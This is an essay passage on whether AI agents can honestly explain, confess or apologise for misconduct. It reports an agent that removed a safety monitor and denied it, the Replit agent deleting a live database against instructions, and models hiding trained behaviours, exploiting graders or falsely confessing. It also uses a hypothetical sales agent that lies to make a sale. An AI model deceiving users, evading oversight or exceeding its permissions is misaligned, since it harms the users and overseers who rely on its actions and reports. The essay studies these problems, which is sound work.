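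In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) asked whether models detect injections or only that something is odd. They added trials in which they injected nothing and instead told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some topic. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 3 32B often reported an injection in these trials too. Even with "the prompt was manipulated" as a separate option, the models couldn't reliably distinguish a manipulated prompt from an injection.

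Some evidence is more positive. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traced how an open model, Gemma 3 27B, detects injections, and found a process too complex to dismiss as a general tendency to answer yes. When the researchers disabled the internal activity that leads the model to refuse requests, its detection rate rose from 10.8 to 63.8 per cent, though false reports also rose, from zero to 7.3 per cent. They suspect that training a model to refuse also teaches it to deny having thoughts. If so, some denials result from that training rather than from having nothing to report. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) goes further and concludes that leading models have privileged access to how they would behave.

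The 2026 survey *Agentic Large Language Models* calls the evidence on privileged access mixed, which seems fair. Most of these experiments plant an artificial state in the model, and noticing such a state is very different from knowing why it told an ordinary lie.

### Reasoning written before the act

Reasoning that a model writes before it answers has an advantage over an explanation it gives later, because it can affect the answer. Researchers test whether this reasoning names the real cause by planting a hint in a question, such as a suggested answer, and seeing whether the model switches to that answer. If it does, the hint changed its answer, and accurate reasoning should mention the hint. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites research from 2025 in which reasoning models that relied on a hint acknowledged it less than 20 per cent of the time. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes another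 study in which reasoning models were substantially more faithful than ordinary ones, though that study used only one kind of hint.

*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews evidence that a model's written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model can't do the task without it. On other tasks, a model may keep writing long after it has settled on its answer.

Understating a guarantee is easy enough to do without writing out a plan, so reasoning that doesn't mention deception is weak evidence that the sales agent is innocent. But if the agent had written, "She will buy the cover if she thinks the guarantee runs out after a year," that would be much better evidence of intent than the apology, because the agent would have written it before it lied and before anyone accused it.

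### Training a model to confess

Developers can also train models to admit misconduct. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking that produces a separate confession after its main answer. The confession lists the instructions the answer should have followed and assesses whether it followed each one. During training, a grader rewards the confession only for honesty, and nothing in it affects the reward for the main answer, so the model isn't penalized for admitting that it cheated.

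In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model labelled its sentences "(12)" and "(18)" although the counts were wrong, then reported in its confession that it had not complied.

In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess an average of 4.4 per cent of the time. OpenAI's wording suggests that this is a share of all answers, not of violations. If so, the model would have failed to confess about 9 per cent of its violations if it misbehaved in half the tests, and about 44 per cent if it misbehaved in a tenth of them. OpenAI says most of the missed confessions came from genuine confusion, and calls the method a proof of concept.

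OpenAI often has no independent record of whether the model complied, so it assumes that telling the truth is easier than inventing a story that would fool the grader. This is plausible for word counts, which the grader can check, but less so for the question "Did you mean to deceive her?", because a made-up motive may be as easy to produce as the real one and as convincing.

Some newer training deals with causes more directly. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) edited prompts, recorded how a model's behaviour changed, and trained the model to predict such changes in itself, which substantially improved its predictions. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) found that a model trained to explain its own behaviour did so better than an outside model did. This could bear on intent as Ward and colleagues define it, which depends on what an agent would have done in different circumstances. If the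 sales agent predicted that it would have told the truth had there been no cover to sell, researchers could test that prediction by removing the cover.

### Confessing to things that didn't happen

A model's confession is good evidence only if innocent models rarely confess. Researchers have known for years that models tend to agree with their users, which is called sycophancy, but recent models differ widely in how easily they give in. In *When Expert Disagreement Hurts* (2026), models answered yes-or-no questions and were then told that an expert disagreed. GPT-5.6-terra abandoned a correct answer for a wrong one in 28 of 250 trials, while Claude Opus 4.8 did so in 3 of 249.

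A question that contains no new information can change a model's answer. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) found that asking "Are you sure?" led models to change 4 to 11 per cent of their answers. When users insisted on something false, models gave up 13 to 27.5 per cent of their correct judgments.

An apology doesn't always mean that the model has conceded. In the simulated conversations in *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), models validated the user in 85 per cent of their replies to a challenge but kept their original claim in 65 per cent, so at least half the replies did both. The sales agent's "I'm sorry" may be only politeness.

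These studies concern disputed facts, and admitting to misconduct may be different. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) comes closer to testing such admissions, because it asked models about bad habits that nobody had trained them to have, such as making up citations. Llama 3.3 70B confessed to four such habits in 17.5 to 20 per cent of its answers, and two newer Qwen models confessed in no more than 2.5 per cent.

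Llama also said it had a "hidden objective" but denied having a "secret objective". Other researchers had trained a version of Llama to exploit flaws in the systems that grade AI answers. That version denied this training, but said yes when asked whether it had a secret objective to take over the world.

Llama 3.3 is an old model, and the Qwen results suggest that false confession isn't inevitable. But a detailed confession can still be false. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) includes one from a control model with no hidden goal. The model admitted to sinister-sounding aims, and the details of its confessions depended largely on the question. A customer who asks "Did you lie to get my money?" may likewise be suggesting the motive that the model then confesses to.

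### The Replit database

In July 2025, an AI coding agent made by the software company Replit deleted a live database belonging to the investor Jason Lemkin. He had been building an app with the agent for nine days, according to a Fast Company article quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*. When he pressed it for an explanation, the agent said it had "panicked" and made "a catastrophic error in judgment", Tom's Hardware reports.

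| The agent's account | What other evidence showed |
| --- | --- |
| It deleted the live data | True: Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed it |
| It broke an instruction not to make changes without permission | True: Lemkin had put the instruction in a file |
| Nobody could undo the deletion | False: Lemkin ran Replit's rollback and got his data back |
| It panicked on seeing an empty database and assumed its command was safe | Masad's statement didn't mention panic |

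The agent was right about what it did and what its instructions were, both of which others could check. It was wrong about the rollback, even though, as The Stack points out, Replit's documentation described the feature. Vanlightly recounts that Lemkin recovered the data only because he ignored the agent's advice. This mistake looks more like ignorance than a cover-up, since an agent trying to play down the damage would be unlikely to say it was permanent.

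Part of the stated motive, which Analytics India Magazine reports, can also be checked. A full log would show whether the agent had looked at a database and found it empty just before it ran the command, but not whether it had panicked. After doing something rash, people often say they panicked, so a model trained on what people write could produce the word whether or not anything like panic had occurred.

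Masad instead said that an agent working in development had deleted data from the production database, which "should never be possible". SFist (2025) reports that Replit then moved to separate development from production. Masad did not address the agent's motive, but his explanation was more useful for preventing another deletion.

### Confabulation and spokespeople

People also give false reasons for what they do without meaning to lie, which psychologists call confabulation. Singh and colleagues cite a 1977 paper by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson. In one of its experiments, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and tended to choose the pair on the far right. They said they chose it for its quality, and none mentioned its position. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) points to other experiments, in which people failed to notice that someone had swapped the thing they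 chose for another. Lindsey's "bread" experiment closely resembles these.

The comparison shows that an explanation can be wrong even when it is fluent and seems sincere. It doesn't show that people are generally mistaken about their intentions. The shoppers didn't know why they preferred one pair, but they knew they were trying to pick the best one. A salesman who lies about a guarantee usually knows he is trying to mislead the customer, even if he is wrong about why he was so greedy that day. Researchers have yet to show that a model has this ordinary knowledge of its own aims.

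A company's spokesperson is a better comparison for a model in a new chat. Suppose a journalist had asked the Australian college's spokesperson why the college dropped its safeguards. She probably wasn't at the meeting, so she would rely on the file, and she would give an answer that suited her employer. The model likewise depends on whatever records it has, and its developer has trained it in how to answer.

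But the spokesperson can ask the people who made the decision, and a court can call them as witnesses, whereas the model has nobody to ask. The model's bias is also harder to predict. A spokesperson will usually defend the company, but training may have made a model's reports too apologetic or too quick to deny that it has any aims. The comparison is less apt when the model is questioned in the conversation where it acted, since it may have some access to its earlier internal states. When courts hold a company to what its spokesperson said, they do so largely because the company authorised her to speak, which doesn't make her account of its motives accurate.

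### How much weight a confession can bear

The value of a confession depends on how often innocent models make the same one. Suppose investigators think there is a 10 per cent chance that an agent aims to mislead customers, and that an agent with this aim would admit it 60 per cent of the time. If agents without it falsely confess 20 per cent of the time, as Llama did on most of those questions, a confession raises the chance to 25 per cent:

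(0.1 × 0.6) / (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 0.25

At Qwen's highest rate of false confession, 2.5 per cent, the same confession raises the chance to about 73 per cent. A denial lowers the chance to about 5 per cent in the first case and 4 per cent in the second.

The 60 per cent figure is invented, and it would be much too high for a model trained to conceal its aims. Cooney and colleagues built 13 models that described a hidden behaviour in their private reasoning and then denied it to the user. A denial from such a model is almost no evidence that it lacks the behaviour.

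Investigators could measure how often the sales agent confesses falsely. They would copy the chat up to the customer's question and run it many times, sometimes asking neutrally why the agent had said "twelve months" and sometimes accusing it of a motive it couldn't have had, such as helping a rival shop. If it admitted to helping the rival as readily as to chasing a sale, its confession would be worthless as evidence of motive. If it named the sale even when asked neutrally, rejected the false accusation and correctly predicted when it would lie again, its account would deserve some weight, though most of the evidence would by then come from the experiments.

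Without such checks, a court shouldn't decide whether an agent had intent based only on its confession or denial. A confession is still worth following up, since it may mention a file, command or instruction that investigators can look for. In the washing-machine case, the log showing that the agent had just read "five years" is better evidence than its apology.

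## What a model should say when a user accuses it

A model often can't establish why it did something, but it still has to reply when a user accuses it. When the washing-machine customer asks the sales agent why it lied, the agent could say that it is only a tool, or apologise as a person would. Or it could tell her what it did, what the purpose seemed to be, and what it can't find out. Developers train models towards particular kinds of answer, so the reply she gets depends partly on how a company decided its product should talk about blame.

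### Three policies

The best argument for the reply "I am only a tool" is that it claims no feelings and directs the customer to people she can complain to or sue. The Decoder's *Anthropic rewrites Claude's rulebook to explain why values matter* warns that describing a chatbot in human terms could be a problem, because users already experience psychological effects when they believe chatbots are conscious. A customer who believed that the agent felt guilty might feel sorry for it and drop her complaint.

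The word "only" is the problem, because a simple tool like a hammer doesn't look up a guarantee and then misstate it. If some AI agents pursue goals during a task, as experiments suggest, the disclaimer leaves out what the customer is asking about. It also favours the company over her. OpenAI answered Florida's lawsuit by calling ChatGPT "a general-purpose tool", so a model that used those words would be repeating its developer's defence.

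Training a model to disclaim agency whenever someone accuses it could also have wider effects. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's description of the values it wants its Claude models to have, discusses a model trained always to recommend professional help when emotional topics come up, even when this isn't in the person's interest. Such a model may learn that it cares more about "covering myself" than about the person. A model trained to disclaim agency could learn the same thing.

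Under the second policy, the agent would say, "I lied to you, I'm ashamed, and I take full responsibility." The customer gets a plain admission, which is what we expect from people who have wronged us, and a model trained to own up might also become more careful. But the agent may not feel shame. Claiming full responsibility is worse, because it implies that the retailer and the developer bear none, and the agent is in no position to know that.

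The third policy is to describe what the act did and what purpose it served, without any claim about feelings. The agent might say, "I gave you a false figure, and it made the extra cover look worth buying." The main argument for this policy is that every part of such a statement can be true. But an agent can easily apply it badly, by lecturing a customer who wants $180 back about machine minds. *Is Claude's genuine uncertainty performative?* quotes a report by Anthropic on one of its own models, which often remarked that it didn't know what it was. Anthropic traced such remarks to training data about Claude's character and judged them "in some cases overly performative". A model following the third policy should therefore mention only the unknowns that bear on the accusation. These include whether it meant to deceive the customer, but not usually whether it is conscious.

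### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

Anthropic wants Claude to take ownership of its mistakes, as a mature adult would, without punishing itself over them. Askell and colleagues also rule out lying, including white lies. *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* quotes the rule that Claude must never deny being an AI to a user who sincerely wants to know. Anthropic allows that Claude might have "some kind of consciousness or moral status", as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic rewrites Claude’s guiding principles*. But it doesn't treat what Claude says about its own consciousness as evidence, because Claude's training material could produce such statements whether or not Claude is conscious. Together, these positions favour owning up to the act without making a confident claim about feeling bad.

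OpenAI published a new edition of its equivalent document, the Model Spec, on 29 October 2026. In it, honesty means being truthful about what the model "knows, does and is uncertain about", according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) reports that the model should make its errors visible, and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) adds that it should flag any evidence of its own misalignment. Accusations often contain false or unsupported premises. An update in August had already clarified how models should handle these, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026).

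An earlier edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec*, from October 2025, barred the model by default from misleading users, whether by making false statements or by withholding something important. It also ruled out white lies and required the model to be forthright about anything it had done that a reasonable user might find surprising, including side effects. Mowshowitz sees little change in philosophy or practice in the new edition.

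The companies have differed on whether a model is a tool. The 2025 edition of OpenAI's rulebook called the assistant "fundamentally a tool", while Askell and colleagues hope that Claude and its successors will help solve humanity's problems "not as a tool" but as active participants. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that the new edition calls the model "GPT" instead of "the assistant", but this change doesn't tell us much about whether OpenAI still considers the model a tool.

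OpenAI and Anthropic have moved closer together on consciousness. According to *James Diacoumis's Shortform*, OpenAI changed its Spec so that its models express uncertainty about whether they are conscious instead of denying it. Claude models used to deny it too. *Claude and Performative Uncertainty* quotes Claude 3.5 Sonnet saying that it had no subjective experiences.

OpenAI and Anthropic also differ, more practically, on whether a model may lie on a business's orders. In an example in OpenAI's 2025 Spec, a business has built a bot called Fred on GPT-4 and tells it to say it doesn't know which model it runs on. When a user asks, the approved answer is that Fred isn't sure. Anthropic lets businesses rename Claude and have it decline to say which model it is, but it doesn't let Claude deny being Claude. A user who accused Fred of lying would have a point, but OpenAI's 2025 rules would let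 Fred go on denying it.

Neither document describes how models actually behave. OpenAI admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. Constantin notes that, a week before the new edition came out, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so.

### "You deleted my files on purpose"

Suppose a man asks an AI agent to free up space on his laptop, and the agent deletes a folder called "old photos" that held the only copies of his wedding pictures.

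The agent can check which command it ran, what he asked for, any plan it wrote down, and whether a backup exists. It can't work out from these why it failed to look for other copies. "It was an accident" claims too little, because the agent chose to delete that folder. "Yes, I did it on purpose" claims too much. The deletion apparently served to free up space, and the agent would have had the same reason to delete the folder if he had kept ten other copies, so losing the pictures was no part of the aim. A better answer would be:

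> I deleted the folder "old photos" at 14:32. You asked me to free up space, but you didn't ask me to delete photos, and I should have checked with you first. My plan lists the folder as a duplicate, but I can't find any sign that I confirmed that. I've stopped making changes, because new files could overwrite the deleted ones. Shall I look for a backup?

This reply doesn't tell him that the pictures are gone for good, which is what Replit's agent wrongly told Jason Lemkin about his database. It also separates what he asked for from what the agent did. OpenAI's 2025 edition used a similar case, in which a user says "clean up my desktop" and the assistant deletes all the files. It classed this as pursuing the wrong objective, separate from errors in carrying out a task the model had understood. The new edition puts both under failures that originate with GPT. Mowshowitz would have kept them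 separate, and the man with the missing photos would probably agree, since wording his requests more carefully would help if the agent misunderstood him, but not if it understood him and picked the wrong folder.

The agent also shouldn't excuse itself by saying it thought the task was a test. In a passage Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI now tells GPT to treat side effects as real even when a task looks like a simulation, unless someone has explicitly told it otherwise.

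### "You lied to me"

If the washing-machine customer goes back to her old chat, the sales agent can compare its own message with the product record. It can't confirm its motive, so saying "I wanted your money" would go beyond what it can establish. But "Sorry for any confusion" would understate what happened, because she wasn't confused.

The word "lie" is awkward, since it usually means saying something you believe is false in order to deceive. The log is good evidence that the agent had the true figure, and weaker evidence that it was trying to deceive her. But quibbling over the word would sound like an evasion, and she is entitled to use it. The agent could reply:

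> I falsely told you that your guarantee lasts twelve months. The product record, which I had opened just before, says five years at no charge. The false figure made the extra cover look worth buying. I can't reliably explain why I gave it. I've cancelled the cover, requested a refund of $180 and sent this chat to the shop's complaints team.

The agent can honestly write the last sentence only if it has done those things, and coding agents often report work they haven't done. If the agent can take payments but not refund them, it should tell her who can give the refund.

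In a new chat without the log of the earlier conversation, the model can say only that the guarantee lasts five years and that anyone who told the user otherwise was wrong. It shouldn't confess to saying something in a conversation it can't read.

### "You are manipulating me for your company"

A woman tells a general-purpose chatbot that she is thinking of cancelling her subscription to it. The chatbot lists four things she would lose, and she accuses it of working for its maker.

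A user who accuses a chatbot of slanting its answer to keep her subscribed may be right. Askell and colleagues call Claude "central to Anthropic's commercial success", and any company that sells subscriptions wants to keep its subscribers. The chatbot can reread its answer to see whether it was one-sided and check its instructions for anything about keeping subscribers, but it can't tell whether training rewarded it for answers that keep people paying. It would therefore be too confident if it replied either "I have no commercial interests" or "Yes, I was designed to exploit you."

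The chatbot could cite its developer's rules against manipulation, but that wouldn't prove much. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) presents the Spec as a target, which a model can miss. Denying that it has instructions to manipulate the user may not prove much either. The 2025 Spec ranked refusing to answer above lying, but ranked even an outright lie above revealing instructions marked confidential.

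The chatbot's best defence is to give her the advice it should have given in the first place:

> My answer was one-sided. I listed what you would lose and left out that you've told me you use this twice a month. I have no instructions in this chat about keeping subscribers, but the company that trained me makes money from subscriptions, and I can't rule out that this affects how I answer. From what you've said, you would save $20 a month by cancelling and lose very little.

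The user can judge most of this reply for herself, unlike a statement about the chatbot's loyalties. If the chatbot did have confidential instructions, it should tell her that it can't discuss them and leave out the sentence saying it has none.

### "You helped someone get hurt"

A woman tells a chatbot that her sister's former husband used it to find out where her sister had moved, and then attacked her. The chatbot has no access to any conversation he had with it, so it can't verify whether he used it, what he typed or what anyone at the company saw.

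A model would be wrong to say "I would never help with something like that," because models sometimes do what their developers forbid. It would also be wrong to say "I am responsible for what happened to your sister." Even if the chatbot did answer the attacker, his questions may have given no sign of danger, and he chose to attack her.

> I'm very sorry about what happened to your sister. I can't see other people's conversations, so I don't know what he asked or what answer he got. I can't rule out that he got help he shouldn't have had. The company that runs this service may have records. The police can request them, and a lawyer can write to the company now and ask it not to delete anything. Is your sister somewhere safe tonight?

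"I'm very sorry" expresses sympathy here without admitting anything. The 2025 Spec included a similar phrase in an approved reply to a man who had cheated on his girlfriend.

The answer should be different if the accuser has the conversation open, because the chatbot can then see what it told the man and whether he had mentioned wanting to hurt anyone. It should tell her both. If the information was easy to find elsewhere, the chatbot could add that, but it shouldn't begin with it. That fact may matter in court, but it doesn't answer whether the chatbot missed a warning.

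### A false charge

A user tells his AI agent, "You emailed my boss behind my back." The agent has edited two spreadsheets in this session and has no email tool.

The danger is that the model apologises anyway, since models sometimes abandon correct answers when users push back. An apology for the email would be a false confession. OpenAI told its models in 2025 that the facts in an answer shouldn't change with how the user phrases the question, and that rule should also apply when the user is angry.

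A flat denial can also overstate what the agent knows. The agent can check its tools and its log for this session, but it would be guessing if it said "No AI sent that," because another agent on the same account, or an earlier session with different permissions, might have sent the email.

> I didn't send that email in this session. I don't have an email tool here, and the log shows only changes to your two spreadsheets. Another app connected to your account could have sent it. If you paste in the email's full header, I can help you work out where it came from.

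If the user repeats the accusation without new evidence, the model should keep its answer. If the user produces a log showing that the agent sent the email, the model should change its answer at once, because a denial can also be false, as the case of OpenAI's agent with the safety monitor shows.

### Can a model apologise?

A person who apologizes usually admits what happened, accepts that it was her fault, regrets it and tries to put it right. A model can do some of these things more honestly than others.

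| Part of an apology | What the sales agent can honestly offer | What it can't |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Admitting the fact | "I told you twelve months, and the record says five years" | An account of a chat it can't read |
| Accepting fault | "I should have given you the figure in the record" | "This is entirely my fault" |
| Regret | "You shouldn't have been misled" | "I feel terrible about this" |
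| Repair | A correction, and a refund if its tools allow one | "It will never happen again" |

The agent can accept fault in a limited sense, by recognising that its answer fell short of a standard any seller should meet, without claiming to be the kind of thing that deserves blame.

A model can express regret if that only means judging that something shouldn't have happened. If regret means feeling bad, nobody knows whether a model can feel it, and what models say about their experiences is easy to change. *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience* (2026) describes earlier research in which telling models to "focus on focus itself" often led them to report subjective experience, although they almost always denied it in the comparison conditions. A model's statement "I feel terrible" therefore gives a customer little evidence that it feels bad.

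Only the retailer or the developer can promise that the agent won't do it again, by changing its instructions, testing it or retraining the model. A person who apologises can remember what she did and try to change, but the copy of the agent that apologises will usually have no memory of the conversation after it ends, and the next customer may hear the same lie.

Someone who thinks an apology needs heartfelt remorse will conclude that we can never know that a model has apologised. They may be right. The agent can offer something closer to what a good complaints department does, and that may satisfy the customer with the useless cover.

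### Grok's two statements

In late December 2025, Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, generated a sexualised image of two young girls at a user's request. Grok's account later posted that it deeply regretted the incident, and several news outlets reported that Grok had apologised. But the post was a response to a user who had asked for a heartfelt apology. In January 2026, Kyle Orland of Ars Technica pointed out that another request, for a defiant non-apology, had produced a reply saying that the image was only pixels and that critics should log off if they couldn't handle innovation.

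Grok's admission that it had produced the image was accurate. Its expression of regret was not evidence of real regret, since Grok had expressed contempt just as readily. The apology also included a claim that xAI was reviewing the matter, but a chatbot's post is a poor source for what its company is doing. xAI was sending journalists an automatic reply that read "Legacy Media Lies".

The headlines helped xAI because they made it look as if somebody had taken responsibility. Grok had no power to take the feature down or compensate anyone. In mid-January, after regulators in several countries intervened, X announced that it would stop Grok from editing pictures to show real people in revealing clothing. This was a form of repair that only the company could make. Reporters could have written that Grok had generated an apology on request and that xAI had not apologised.

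### Does blaming the AI let the company off?

Psychologists have tested whether people blame companies less when an AI is involved. In *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, Minjoo Joo (2024) gave people stories based on real cases in which AI systems did something wrong. People blamed the AI more when they thought of it as having a human-like mind, for example after reading a description that gave it a name, an age and a hobby. Seeing the AI this way reduced the company's share of the blame when people had to divide it between the parties, but not when they rated each party separately.

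So blaming the AI doesn't necessarily make people think better of the company. But some real decisions involve dividing blame, as when a jury splits damages between defendants or a headline has room for only one culprit.

Yochanan Bigman and colleagues found that denying an AI any motive can protect a company too. In *Algorithmic discrimination causes less moral outrage than human discrimination*, people were less outraged when an algorithm discriminated than when a person did, largely because they didn't think the algorithm was prejudiced. They were also less likely to hold the company legally liable. In *AI as a moral crumple zone* (2020), Jess Hohenstein and Malte Jung had people chat through a messaging app. When a conversation went badly, people held their human partner less responsible if the app had suggested replies.

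Saying "I take full responsibility" could therefore shield the retailer by giving the customer somebody else to blame, and saying "I am only a tool" could shield it by making the lie look like a malfunction. This is an inference, because none of these experiments tested an AI that accepted or refused blame in its own words. Researchers could test it by showing people the same sales chat with three different endings, one for each policy, and asking how much the retailer was at fault. Given Joo's results, they should ask for separate blame ratings as well as shares of blame.

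The agent also can't honestly say that the retailer made it lie, because its instructions didn't mention the guarantee, or that the retailer had nothing to do with it, because the retailer told it to raise revenue. If the customer asks about the retailer's part and the instructions aren't confidential, the agent could say that the retailer had told it to raise revenue, that nobody had told it to misstate guarantees, and that it doesn't know what testing the retailer did. If the instructions are confidential, the agent can tell her that it has instructions it can't share, so that she knows what to ask the retailer for.

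Developers have a conflict of interest here, because they train the model and its answer may blame them. The goals listed in the 2025 Spec include protecting OpenAI from "legal and reputational harm". Askell and colleagues ask Claude to weigh harm that its own conduct could do to Anthropic, but otherwise to be as candid about Anthropic as about anyone else. Outsiders can check whether a model meets that standard. They could give it the same log and accusation twice, once naming its own developer as the company responsible and once naming a rival, and see whether it is more forgiving of its own developer.
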